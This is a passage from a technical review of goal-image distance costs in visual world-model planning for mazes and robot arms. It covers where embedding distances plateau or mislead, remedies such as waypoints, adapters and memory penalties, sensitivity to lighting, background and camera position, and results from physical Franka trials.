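All six compare two whole images directly. A wall looks the same in the current view and the goal image, so it largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference comes mostly from the ball and is a poor guide to whether the ball can get from one place to the other. Sakib and colleagues conclude that, when walls lie between the two positions, comparing whole images inherently works only over short distances. Results from other studies suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

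### Two-Room: flat at 80 units, falling beyond 120

Joyjeet Singh measured the plateau directly in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, using a reproduction of LeWM trained on Two-Room. Singh rendered recorded positions, encoded the images, and compared embedding distance with straight-line distance for 7,140 pairs of positions.

| True distance, in arena units | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|
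| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The encoder distance stops rising when positions are about 80 units apart and falls beyond about 120. Positions less than 20 units apart already have 77% of the largest average distance. The fall is under 4%, but a planner picks the option with the smallest distance, however small the margin, so it can still choose to move away from the goal.

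The planner's results follow the same pattern. With goals 100 steps ahead, it solved every episode with the goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot finished further from the goal than it had started. Prediction errors don't explain the failures well. When Singh ran the world model 75 steps ahead, three times the planner's horizon, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

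Singh then replaced the cost function and left the encoder and world model unchanged. One replacement decoded the dot's position from the embedding and used straight-line distance. The other was a small network that estimated the number of steps between the current and goal embeddings, which it learned from how far apart frames were in recordings. To test whether each cost function accounted for the wall, Singh compared pairs of positions in the same room with equally distant pairs on opposite sides of the wall.

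| Cost function | Extra cost across the wall | Goals reached, 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Squared embedding distance | −4% | 26% |
| Decoded position | 0% | 88% |
| Learned number of steps | +24% | 98% |

Only the learned cost assigned a greater distance to positions across the wall, and it gave the best planning results. The position cost doesn't account for the wall but still closed most of the gap, so the plateau seems to have caused more failures in this environment than the wall's misleading slope. This is perhaps partly because the routes were short. With the learned cost, the dot typically arrived in 24 to 49 steps, and the planning horizon was 25 steps, so many plans could reach past the doorway.

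The two repairs ranked in the opposite order on the weights released by LeWM's original developers, where the position cost reached 70% and the learned cost 34%, against 14% for the original distance. The learned cost was at first trained only on embeddings of real images, but the planner applied it to predicted embeddings. This mismatch raised its average error from 10.4 to 18.0 steps on these weights, but only from 12.5 to 12.9 on Singh's main version. Training on predicted embeddings as well reduced the 18.0-step error to 8.2. The 34% was measured after this correction.

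Singh also compared four trained versions of LeWM. In two of them, the embedding distance kept rising with true distance, and the planner reached 80% and 66% of the distant goals. In the other two, it flattened, and the planner reached 26% and 14%. All four compare whole images by straight-line distance, so this measure doesn't always flatten at long range. The cause of the difference is unknown, because the versions differed in how many past frames they used, how they encoded actions and how they scaled pixels, and each comes from a single training run. Singh also reports that planning success fell as one-step predictions became more accurate. The published errors don't support this for all four versions, since the one that reached 14% predicted less accurately than the one that reached 26%.

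### Curves and maps for frozen encoders

Singh's encoders were all trained on Two-Room, but Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also included a frozen one in *LiND-JEPA*. They encoded every fifth frame of 50 expert recordings in Two-Room and plotted the squared distance between each frame's encoding and the goal's, as a share of its starting value, against the walking distance left. The curves flattened as walking distance grew for the task-trained LeWM and SD-JEPA and for DINO-WM, which uses frozen DINOv2 features. Walking distance includes the detour through the doorway, so this plot compares the reward with the real route, whereas Singh's table used straight-line distance.

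The flattening did not affect all the planners equally. These are the success rates of Shen and colleagues on Two-Room, from images alone:

| Model | Encoder | Goals 25 steps away | Goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | DINOv2, frozen | 100% | 65% |
| LeWM | Task-trained | 87% | 22% |
| SD-JEPA | Task-trained | 87% | 22% |
| LiND-JEPA | Task-trained | 100% | 94% |

DINO-WM lost a third of its successes when the goals moved further away, but it still succeeded about three times as often as LeWM. Evidently, a curve that looks flat on average can still have enough slope for many episodes to succeed. LiND-JEPA kept a clearer relation between embedding distance and walking distance over a longer range. One part of its embedding has to change linearly with each action, and that part followed walking distance best. The results for LiND-JEPA and the better versions of LeWM show that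 training can make whole-image comparison useful over longer distances.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos, in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, drew maps that show where the reward for a single goal points the wrong way. They used two frozen encoders, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learned from photographs by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts. In DotWall, an environment much like the two-room example, both encoders gave low costs around the goal, but further away the costs could favour positions across the wall or fail to reward movement towards the only passage. The severity of these errors varied from goal to goal.

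Mylonas and Spyropoulos then measured the I-JEPA maps on 16 combinations of wall, doorway and goal, with 688 positions in each. Over the whole map, the position with the shorter route also had the lower embedding distance to the goal in 71.9% of pairs. Within the room opposite the goal, the figure was only 48.5%, slightly worse than chance. The overall figure obscures this failure because it also includes the goal's room, where the reward works. Near the doorway, 39.2% of the steps that shortened the route increased the embedding distance. In recordings of physical robots, such steps appear as bumps in the distance curve.

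The planner's results showed the same split. It solved 21 of 25 episodes that started in the goal's room and 6 of 25 that started in the other room. When the wall blocked the straight path to the goal, it solved 4 of 23.

To repair the reward, Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a small trainable network, an adapter, between the frozen encoder and the distance calculation. They first ran the planner from starting points near each goal, where the original distance worked, and trained the adapter to give later frames of successful attempts a smaller distance to the goal. They then moved the starting points further out and repeated this. Success from the opposite room rose from 6 to 24 of 25. With walls and doorways in new places, the adapter correctly ordered 77.1% of pairs in the opposite room. They never gave it the true route lengths, so the frozen embeddings must already have contained much of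 the information needed to find a route around the walls.

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) changes the distance similarly, by training recorded paths to run straighter through the embedding space. The resulting distance maps closely matched the true number of steps to the goal in two mazes. According to *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026), the versions based on DINOv2 kept the encoder frozen and trained a projector on top of it. As with the adapter, the reward therefore no longer comes from a frozen encoder alone.

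A distance can be useful even if it ranks some parts of the maze incorrectly. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) compares several task-trained encoders and finds that planning success tracked the smoothness of paths in the embedding space more closely than the ranking of distances across the whole maze. Planning with one encoder worked well for hard goals in a U-shaped maze, although its distance barely reflected the maze's layout. A planner compares states only a few steps apart at each decision, so a small but consistent slope in the distance can be enough.

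### How planners get stuck

A planner that replans every few steps could in principle correct its mistakes, but it often repeats them because its choice depends only on the current view and the goal image. If a plan leads back to an earlier view, the planner tends to choose the same actions again. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering*, call a region that the planner keeps returning to a latent trap. They prove that, for a planner without memory, the upper bound on the chance of escape at each step doesn't rise with time spent in the trap. Roboticists met the same difficulty in the 1980s and 1990s with potential fields, which draw a robot towards its goal and push it away from obstacles.

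A plateau produces wandering instead. Sakib and colleagues followed LeWM through PointMaze-Medium and found that only 48% of its decisions ended closer to the goal. A simple calculation shows how far short this falls. If each decision moves the ball s hops and has a probability p of moving it closer, the expected progress per decision is

(2p − 1) · s

The goal was 34 hops away, and the planner had 16 decisions of about 5 hops each. To reach the goal, the ball had to get an average of 2.1 hops closer per decision, which requires the probability p that a decision moves it toward the goal to be about 0.71. At p = 0.5 the ball moves at random, and the time it takes to reach the goal grows with the square of the distance.

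Planning further ahead helps more than trying more plans. When Sakib and colleagues doubled the plan length on PointMaze-Medium, success rose from 6% to 22%. More than tripling the number of plans raised it only to 14%, and doing both raised it to 28%. On Two-Room, longer plans raised success from 58% to 76%, and more plans made no clear difference.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) finds that a world model guides actions reliably only when the target lies within the imagined plan or slightly beyond it. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend that range, which varied only between five and ten steps with different encoders. With the same amount of computing, the success rate was 47% when plans could reach as far as the goal and 30% when they stopped short of it. But prediction errors build up over longer plans, so lengthening them helps only up to a point.

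### Waypoints on recorded routes

If the distance works only near its target, one option is to give the planner nearer targets. Sakib and colleagues did this with Graph Anchors, a method they also used on Push-T. It links recorded frames that follow each other in time or have very similar embeddings, finds the shortest path to the goal, and uses the frame six links ahead on that path as the planner's temporary goal image. It picks a new one after each short stretch of movement.

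| Task | Encoder | Distance to the final goal | With waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Medium, 200 steps | LeWM, task-trained | 13% | 85% |
| PointMaze-Large, 400 steps | LeWM, task-trained | 8% | 87% |
| Two-Room, 75 steps | LeWM, task-trained | 31% | 93% |
| Two-Room, 75 steps | DINOv2, frozen | 70% | 95% |

Graph Anchors also scores a plan by its closest approach to the waypoint instead of by where it ends. This change made little difference on PointMaze-Medium. The new targets alone raised success from 12% to 85%, while the new scoring with the old target gave 9%. The encoder, world model and search were therefore good enough to cross the maze, and the distance to a remote goal image had been holding them back. Moving the waypoints out to twelve hops cut success to 35%, as expected from the ranking test.

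The method relies on similar embeddings coming from physically close positions, because a link through a wall would produce an impossible route. Sakib and colleagues checked all 994,834 links between similar frames on PointMaze-Medium and found none that crossed a wall. The recordings had to cover the route but didn't have to show skilled driving, since a graph built from random movement gave 90%.

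Waypoints don't make up for a poor world model. On PointMaze-Medium, DINO-WM scored only 20% even with waypoints, and Sakib and colleagues say it couldn't reliably reach targets six hops away. The results also depend somewhat on the training run. On PointMaze-Large, a second LeWM trained in the same way scored 76%, compared with 87% for the first.

*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), by another group, proposes a similar remedy. It attributes the failures to distant goals that require first moving away from the goal, and gives an unchanged LeWM nearer targets taken from recordings. When Sakib and colleagues rebuilt the method, it solved 80% of the same PointMaze-Medium episodes and 97% of those in Two-Room. However, it requires the number of steps to the goal as an input. When that input was three times the true number, success fell to 11% in PointMaze-Medium and 2% in Two-Room.

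### A memory of places already visited

Zhao and colleagues left the goal image alone and gave the planner a memory. During an episode, their method stores the embeddings of views the robot has actually seen and makes plans that end near them more expensive:

cost = d + λ · c · r

Here d is the squared goal distance at the end of the plan, r is the plan's similarity to the stored views, from 0 to 1, c is the average goal distance of all the candidate plans, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for similarity. Suppose the ball is stuck in a dead end. A plan that stays there has d = 100 and r = 0.9, and a plan that leaves has d = 130 and r = 0.1. With c = 115 and λ = 1.5, the total penalized distance is 255 for staying and 147 for leaving, so the planner chooses the plan that leaves, even though its goal distance is larger.

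Adding the memory to DINO-WM, which uses frozen DINOv2 features, raised success from 44.7% to 100% on long PointMaze episodes and from 75.3% to 94.7% on long episodes with a wall. Zhao and colleagues fixed the settings before running these tests. On the shorter PointMaze episodes, the original planner solved every episode without the memory.

They also tested whether the memory itself caused the escapes. They took 160 moments at which LeWM was stuck, across four tasks, replayed each episode to that point, and continued it with different cost functions. In FourRoom, a task with walls and doors, the planner then reached the goal 20% of the time with the original cost, 38% with the memory, and 5% with random changes to the cost about as large as the memory's. Changing the cost at random was therefore not enough. In the two object tasks, Push-T and Cube, the memory didn't improve success from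 these moments, although it did over whole episodes.

Escape can be slow, because the memory gains at most one view each time the planner replans. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, leaving a deep dead end took a median of 53 steps. The added penalty can also push the robot away from a goal it has nearly reached, though Zhao and colleagues saw this in only one of the 100 episodes they checked. The method counteracts the effects of a flat or misleading distance reward but doesn't correct the reward itself.

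### DINO-WM's high scores, with and without coordinates

DINO-WM's best result at long range looks like strong evidence against all these failures. On PointMaze-Large, with goals 400 steps away, it scored between 95% and 100% in three runs of 20 episodes. But its default cost adds the ball's true coordinates to the image features. Sakib and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| What the DINO-WM cost compared | Success |
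|---|---|
| Image and coordinates | 100%, 95%, 100% |
| Coordinates only | 95% |
| Image only | 70% |

The image features added little or nothing to the coordinates, so the 100% result is almost no evidence about the reward from the frozen encoder. The same doubt may apply to the DINO-WM scores of Zhao and colleagues, who used the official planner. It doesn't apply to the Two-Room scores of Shen and colleagues, who removed the coordinates.

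Even so, 70% from images alone is a good result in a maze where LeWM reached 8%, and it is hard to reconcile with a DINOv2 distance that ranks moves almost at chance beyond six to nine hops. Several things could explain the gap. The planner had 800 steps, which gave it time to wander. DINO-WM also compares all 196 squares of the image, while the ranking test averaged each encoder's features down to a 4 by 4 grid and may have lost some of the ball's position. Sakib and colleagues also ran the ranking test on a different maze.

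Straight-line distance between coordinates takes no account of walls, yet planning with that distance alone solved 95% of the episodes, much as the position cost had solved 88% in Two-Room. A planner with enough time, or with plans long enough to extend past the next corner, can often get around a wall anyway, but it has more trouble when the distance stops changing altogether.

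## Lighting, background, distractors and camera position

In the mazes and the Meta-World tests, the goal image and the robot's view came from the same renderer, with the same light, background and camera. In a real kitchen, a photograph taken in the morning may not match the afternoon view even when every object is in place, and the robot can't remove that mismatch. Few experiments change just one of these factors and measure a frozen encoder's distance to the goal image. There appear to be none for lighting or for a camera moved after the goal photograph was taken. Most of the evidence comes from planners' success rates or from other kinds of reward.

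### When a mismatch changes the ranking

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for how far a drawer is open and one for brightness. The goal image's embedding is (10, 0). Under the same light, the shut drawer is at (0, 0), the partly open drawer at (6, 0) and the open drawer at (10, 0). The table gives each drawer's distance to the goal under that light and under three invented changes.

| Drawer | Same light | Brightness up by 5 | Brightness up by 1, 11 or 12, depending on the arm | First number up by 8 |
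|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 10 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 2 |
| Partly open | 4 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 4 |
| Open | 0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 8 |

When brightness rises by 5 everywhere, the distances keep the same order, so a planner that only compares plans still chooses the open drawer. But a rule that counts the task as done when the distance is below 2 now fails on the finished scene. The reward for the last stage of opening also shrinks from 4 to 1.4, so other small differences can more easily outweigh it.

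The next column could describe a lamp behind the robot, so that the arm casts a shadow over the scene as it reaches for the drawer. The offset grows as the task advances, and the shut drawer scores best. In the last column the offset is the same for every state, but the order reverses because the light alters the number that tracks the drawer. A constant offset is certain to be harmless only if it is at right angles to the changes the task produces, and an encoder's training doesn't guarantee that. Delta features would cancel a constant offset, provided the robot's starting and current frames share the new light.

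*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses thresholds. It matches short clips of the robot to clips from one successful demonstration, using an adapted version of DINOv3. The robot earns reward only if the best match passes a threshold and lies further along the demonstration than before. Yang and colleagues set the thresholds by comparing the demonstration with itself, under its own lighting. If new lighting lowered every similarity score equally, the best match would stay the same but might no longer pass. They found that too strict a threshold suppresses useful rewards, and lower scores would have the same effect.

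### Lighting

One could easily test the effect of lighting in a simulator by rendering the same states under two lamps, keeping the goal image unchanged, and counting the pairs of states whose order by distance to the goal changes. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that robot policies kept 90–100% success under moving shadows, different colour temperatures and 500-fold changes in brightness. But those policies choose actions directly, without computing a distance to a goal image, and training can teach them to ignore lighting.

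The encoders may also differ in how sensitive they are to these changes. Ma and colleagues describe training VIP with random cropping, as R3M was. Yang and colleagues also varied the colours of RARM's training clips, partly to make it robust to changes in lighting.

When a robot plans with a world model, measuring how far a lighting change moves the embedding of a single image may not be enough. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) compares a clean image with a noisy copy after a world model has rolled both forward under the same actions. The gap between the two predictions after several steps captured increases in planning cost that the gap between the starting embeddings missed. The main tests used Gaussian noise, and further tests used blur and resizing. They show how a visual disturbance can grow during prediction, but they don't measure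 the effect of lighting changes.

### Background

In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) ran DINO-WM on PointMaze and Push-T after changing only the background or adding moving dots. They used 50 pairs of start and goal per condition. The counts below are calculated from their success rates.

| Successes out of 50 | No change | Slight change | Colour gradient | Large change | Large gradient | Moving dots |
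|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 40 | 36 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 39 |
| PointMaze, varied backgrounds in training | 41 | 41 | 41 | 34 | 32 | 41 |
| PointMaze, added trained layer | 39 | 40 | 38 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 24 | 19 | 19 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Push-T, added trained layer | 18 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 15 |

The first two rows help to separate the effect of the goal distance from that of the predictor. DINO-WM keeps DINOv2 frozen, so varying the backgrounds in 40% of the training data changed only how well the model predicted. Across the four changed backgrounds, the planner lost 42 successes with ordinary training and 16 with varied training. It lost none under the slight change or the ordinary gradient, so the goal distance was still good enough there. This would be less surprising if the goal image also had the new background, because most of the mismatch would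 cancel. If the planner kept DINO-WM's default cost, which includes the ball's true coordinates, those coordinates would also have protected it.

The arm-and-shadow example suggests that a gradient should do more harm than a uniform change, because the background colour behind the ball then varies with its position. The large gradient did more harm than the large uniform change in PointMaze, but less in Push-T. Fifty episodes per condition are too few to establish either difference.

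Toso and colleagues' remedy is a small trained layer between the frozen encoder and the predictor. The layer is trained so that the distance between two views matches the discounted distance between their predicted next states, which should shrink differences that don't affect what happens next. With the layer, the planner was much more robust, even though training included no altered backgrounds, but it solved fewer Push-T episodes on the normal background. The layer changes both the distance and the predictor's input, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two caused the original failures.

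The most dramatic figure for DINO-WM compares two different sets of goals. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports 10% success on Push-T with a changed background colour, compared with 94% without changes. The 94% is for goals from expert demonstrations, while the 10% is for goals from random movement, on which DINO-WM reached only 12% even with normal colours. A later version, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), gives a matching baseline of 20%. If the 20% and 10% each come from 50 episodes, as the rounding suggests, the difference is five successes, which could be chance. Changing the colour of the disc or the block lowered success only to 18%.

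Start and goal came from the same recorded trajectory, so the goal image presumably had the new colours too. The tests therefore measure the effect of an unfamiliar scene more than that of a mismatched goal image. The task-trained LeWM's success rate fell from 50.8% to 6% when the background colour changed. It did better with green backgrounds than with red, blue or purple ones, which Maes and colleagues link to a green marker in the normal scene. Its prediction errors were about as large in successful episodes as in failed ones, so average prediction error doesn't explain which plans failed.

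Toso and colleagues also examined the frozen embeddings directly, by placing three maze states on three backgrounds. Changing the background clearly shifted the embedding of the same state along the direction in which DINOv2's embeddings varied most. *GIRL* (2026) claims the opposite, that DINOv2's embedding changes little with the background and sharply with a simulated body's posture. Both can be right, because *GIRL* refers to a single summary embedding of the whole image, whereas DINO-WM compares every patch.

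A summary embedding may ignore the background and still make a poor reward. In *DOCK*, Liu and Ding (2026) took 360 states from six families of simulated manipulation tasks, ran 300 candidate plans from each state, and compared how goal distance and true progress ranked the plans. They tried patch features, averages and, where available, summary embeddings from DINOv2, DINOv3, V-JEPA 2 and R3M. No version exceeded a rank correlation of 0.144, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

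Even an unchanged background can contribute most of the distance. In the same tests, background patches contributed 64% of the DINOv3 distance, the robot 33% and the object 3%. This is possible because the embeddings of many background patches also change slightly when the arm moves. Sakib and colleagues had found 72–79% in the robot's patches in Meta-World, but there the robot filled half the image, the encoder was DINOv2, and they compared start frames with goal frames instead of the outcomes of candidate plans. In both studies, the object contributed little. A large background contribution doesn't affect how plans rank if it is the same for every plan, so Liu and Ding also measured how much each region contributed to the differences between plans. The object accounted for 0.3% of those differences.

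Removing the background from the comparison sounds like an obvious remedy, and *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) recommends it. Its tests randomly altered the backgrounds of two simulated tasks. DINO features needed fewer attempts than pixel distance in opening a box, but more in sliding a brick. Liu and Ding tried several ways of restricting the distance to the object, on 21 placement tasks in simulated kitchens. They also rendered the scenes with and without the arm:

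| What the planner compared | Tasks solved, arm hidden | Tasks solved, arm visible | Rank correlation, arm hidden | Rank correlation, arm visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All DINOv3 patches | 8 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Patches under the object in the goal image | 8 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Average of the object's own patches | 9 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Centre of the object's outline | 9 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
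| True object position | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing only the patches where the object should end up didn't help, probably because that spot looks equally empty whether the object is 10 cm or 50 cm away. When all patches were compared, hiding the arm let the planner solve more tasks but lowered the rank correlation for the first set of plans from 0.20 to 0.05. The arm's weight therefore can't be the only problem with the full distance here. When the arm is holding the object, the arm's position may help show where the object is. Hiding the arm did improve the rankings based on the object's own patches or its outline, perhaps because a visible arm can cover part of the object.

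Results from policies that take frozen features as input are only indirect evidence about backgrounds. They suggest that robustness to changes in surface appearance varies between encoders. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), policies using DINOv2 features succeeded in 65–72% of episodes at three levels of changed appearance. Policies using I-JEPA and masked-autoencoder features succeeded in at most 47% and 35%, respectively, at the first level.

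### Added objects

A moving object that the robot doesn't touch will be in the same place at the end of every candidate plan of equal length. It adds roughly the same amount to each plan's distance, so the plans' ranking should stay mostly the same if the predictions are right. But when a policy learns from the reward at each step, the object's movement raises and lowers that reward whatever the robot does.

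The results for DINO-WM only partly fit this. With moving dots, it lost one success out of 40 in PointMaze but 18 out of 24 in Push-T. The Push-T model was trained on only 1,000 samples, so poor prediction is a likely reason for the larger drop.

*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) gives individual examples of such a prediction fault. With an unfamiliar object in view, DINO-WM predicted that a failing plan would succeed, and in another case it erased the target, a green pepper, from the predicted scene. No goal distance could rank those plans properly, because it would be scoring outcomes that never happen. In one of these examples, a vision-language model judged the predicted images rather than a goal distance.

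*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds increasing numbers of moving, target-like objects to Two-Room, Push-T and a cube task. Models trained on clean scenes did much worse as the number rose, and training them on equally cluttered scenes didn't reliably restore their success. Maes and colleagues tested static clutter by covering parts of the Push-T image with squares. Their task-trained models tolerated a few squares, but success dropped quickly as more were added. They did not run that test on DINO-WM.

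### Camera position

The kitchen tests of VIP used three cameras, and the goal image always came from the camera in use, so the tests compare viewpoints but don't show what happens when a camera moves after the goal image is taken. VIP's reward agreed closely with the hand-written one from at least one camera on eight of the 12 tasks, which means they agreed closely in between 8 and 24 of the 36 combinations of task and camera.

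The viewpoint may not explain all the differences between cameras. For each camera, Ma and colleagues compared the two rewards on steps the planner took while following that camera's reward, so the steps differed between cameras too. Scoring one fixed set of motions, recorded from all three cameras, would isolate the effect of viewpoint. Ma and colleagues note that some tasks became harder from certain viewpoints, which also affects the success rates.

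V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to the camera for a different reason. Its predictor receives commands such as "move 5 cm along this axis" but no information about the camera's position, so it has to infer the direction of the axis from the picture. Assran and colleagues point out that the robot's base is often out of view, which leaves the direction ambiguous. They tried several camera positions by hand and chose one that worked in all their experiments. The errors they measured as the camera moved were rotations of the inferred axis.

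This is a fault of action prediction, and it can occur even when the goal distance is perfect. If the inferred axis is off by 20 degrees, a planned 10 cm movement ends about 3.5 cm from the predicted place. The arm still covers about 94% of the planned distance in the intended direction. If it only has to reach a point, it can correct its course by taking a new picture after each move, but a grasp leaves less room for error.

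Liu and Ding's placement tests show that prediction errors and a faulty distance can occur in the same system. With the arm hidden, planning with V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder succeeded in 6 of 21 tests when the simulator supplied the outcomes and in 1 when the released predictor did. With the arm visible, the counts were 3 and 0. Prediction errors account for the drop from 6 to 1, but the planner that used the true object position solved 15, so the distance was also at fault.

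Tests that change the camera during or between evaluations use other rewards. *MARVL* (2026) reports that switching cameras every five steps along a correct trajectory made the raw reward from a vision-language model fluctuate drastically. A robot rewarded for changes in this score would gain or lose reward at each switch even if it hadn't moved. Fine-tuning the encoder largely removed the fluctuations.

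*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares learned reward models on a Meta-World episode with and without a camera zoom. The average reward changed by 314% for one model, VIPER, and by 1.4% for the paper's own model. With the zoom, VIPER's reward was lower across much of the episode, while that of another model, Diffusion Reward, was higher. Shifts in one direction like these would affect decisions based on a reward threshold more than a ranking by reward.

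Using several cameras can reduce the dependence on any one view. In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted a learned reward model to judge simultaneous views together, using the cameras' geometry. The adapted model's errors in estimated progress were 41–69% smaller than those from averaging separate predictions for each view. *RoboLab* tested policies, so its evidence is again indirect. The wrist camera often had to stay close to its usual position, while moving the external camera mattered less.

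## Trials on physical robots

It is harder to tell why a trial failed on a physical robot than in a simulator, which can reproduce a scene exactly and give the true positions of objects. In the first physical trials, in 2022, distance to the goal image only determined how strongly a policy copied each step of a recording. Since 2025, planners have also used this distance to choose a physical arm's movements directly.

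### Copying the steps that earn the most reward

Ma and colleagues gave a Franka arm four tabletop tasks: closing a drawer, pushing a bottle to a line, putting a toy watermelon on a plate and folding a towel. They recorded 20 demonstrations of each task except closing the drawer, for which they combined 10 demonstrations with 20 failed attempts to make learning harder. The objects' starting positions varied. They used the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames as the goal.

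They trained the policies with reward-weighted regression, which minimises

L(π) = −mean of [ exp(τ · R) · log π(a | φ(o)) ]

over all recorded steps. Here o is the camera image, φ(o) its embedding, a the recorded action, and π(a | φ(o)) the probability that the policy would choose that action. R is the step's reward, the amount by which it shortened the goal distance. If every weight exp(τ · R) were 1, this would be ordinary behaviour cloning. With τ = 1, the policy copies a step that shortens the distance by 2 with weight 7.4, and one that lengthens it by 2 with weight 0.14. With τ = 0.1, the weights are 1.22 and 0.82.

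Each method had ten attempts per task:

| Successes out of 10 | Close drawer | Push bottle | Melon on plate | Fold towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIP, with its reward | 10 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| VIP, behaviour cloning | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| R3M, with its reward | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| R3M, behaviour cloning | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No pretrained encoder, behaviour cloning | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting by VIP's reward raised VIP's total from 13 to 34 successes out of 40. The two VIP rows share an encoder and the same recordings, so the weighting must have caused the gain, but it is less clear how. Ma and colleagues used τ = 1 for the drawer and 0.1 for the other tasks. If the distance matched VIP's training target exactly, it would change by at most 1 per step, and at τ = 0.1 all the weights would lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Such similar weights seem unable to explain the towel task's rise from 2 successes to 9.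 The trained distances may change faster than the target, or the program may have divided by τ, as is usual for a temperature, instead of multiplying by it.

R3M's reward clearly helped with the drawer, where two thirds of the recordings were failures that a policy should not copy. The gain from 5 to 7 with the bottle could be due to chance.

The zeros for the melon and the towel are harder to explain. R3M also scored zero there without any reward, so its features may not have given the policy the information it needed. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) shows how much features alone can matter on a physical robot. With encoders used only as input to policies on a two-armed robot, average success was 50% with DINOv2, 41% with DINOv3 and 17% with CLIP. Camera placement may also have hurt R3M. Ma and colleagues used one view for all tasks, whereas R3M's developers had chosen a camera angle for each task in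 their own trials.

However, VIP did little better than R3M on these two tasks without a reward, with 1 and 2 successes, and its reward raised these to 6 and 9. A policy that starts weak can therefore still gain a lot from a reward, which gives some reason to suspect R3M's reward as well. As in the simulated tests, pairing one encoder's features with the other's reward would have helped to separate the two explanations, and here it would have needed no new demonstrations. Using the same τ for both encoders may also have put R3M at a disadvantage, because how steeply a given τ weights steps depends on the scale of the encoder's distances.

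Ma and colleagues also describe how the melon attempts failed. Policies trained with VIP's reward at least grasped the melon. Those trained with the other methods did not, and often pushed it against the outer edge of the plate. Pushing it there resembles a false match, because a melon touching the plate may look much like a melon on the plate. But policies trained without a reward failed the same way, and Ma and colleagues give no goal distances for the final views. Poor imitation of the reaching movement would explain these failures equally well.

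These trials were unlikely to produce false matches because their policies, like those in the offline ZeST test, learned only from recordings. Even a reward that tracked only the hand could often have favoured useful steps.

Ma and colleagues also trained a new encoder with VIP's objective on each task's recordings alone and then froze it. With or without the reward, the resulting policies solved none of the tasks, and the arm's safety check stopped almost all of their attempts. Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting to the small number of recordings.

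### Bumps in the distance to the goal

Over a recorded demonstration, the distance to the last frame should mostly fall. At each bump, where it rises instead, the reward punishes a step that a person chose to demonstrate. Ma and colleagues measured the share of such steps in their robot recordings, which are 50 frames long and so contain 49 steps each:

| Encoder | Steps at which the distance rose | Bumps per recording |
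|---|---|---|
| VIP | 24.3% | 12 |
| R3M | 32.3% | 16 |
| ImageNet ResNet | 36.6% | 18 |
| MoCo | 38.0% | 19 |
| CLIP | 43.8% | 21 |

From one frame to the next, CLIP's distance was not much better than one that changed at random, which would rise at about half of the steps. VIP's distance also had far fewer very large jumps in either direction than R3M's. Such jumps matter in reward-weighted regression because the exponential turns a single one into a very large or very small weight.

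VIP also had the fewest bumps on clips from Ego4D, the human video dataset it was trained on. For every encoder except R3M, the robot recordings produced fewer bumps than the human clips. This is partly to be expected, because each robot recording shows one complete task, while a 50-frame clip of daily life may not lead to any goal.

Necessary detours cause some bumps, but all five encoders processed the same recordings, so detours can't easily explain why CLIP had almost twice as many bumps as VIP. The short interval between frames probably inflates all the counts. At 25 frames per second, the arm moves so little between frames that a slight flicker in the image can affect the distance more than the movement does.

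A low bump count is also weak evidence that an encoder tracks the object. If the gripper moves steadily towards its final position, even a distance that doesn't depend on the object will have few bumps. Only VIP and R3M went on to physical trials, too few to show whether bump counts predict success.

### V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested a planner on physical Franka arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with a single uncalibrated camera. Before each move, the planner searched for the one action whose predicted outcome was closest to the goal image. The search drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and took about 16 seconds in total.

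The main comparison was Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Octo also receives a goal image but chooses actions directly, without computing a distance to that image.

| Task | Goal images | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 7 | 6 | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0% |
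| Move a held cup | 1 | 9 | 6 | 15% |
| Move a held box | 1 | 8 | 7 | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 3 | 8 | 8 | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 3 | 8 | 5 | 10% |

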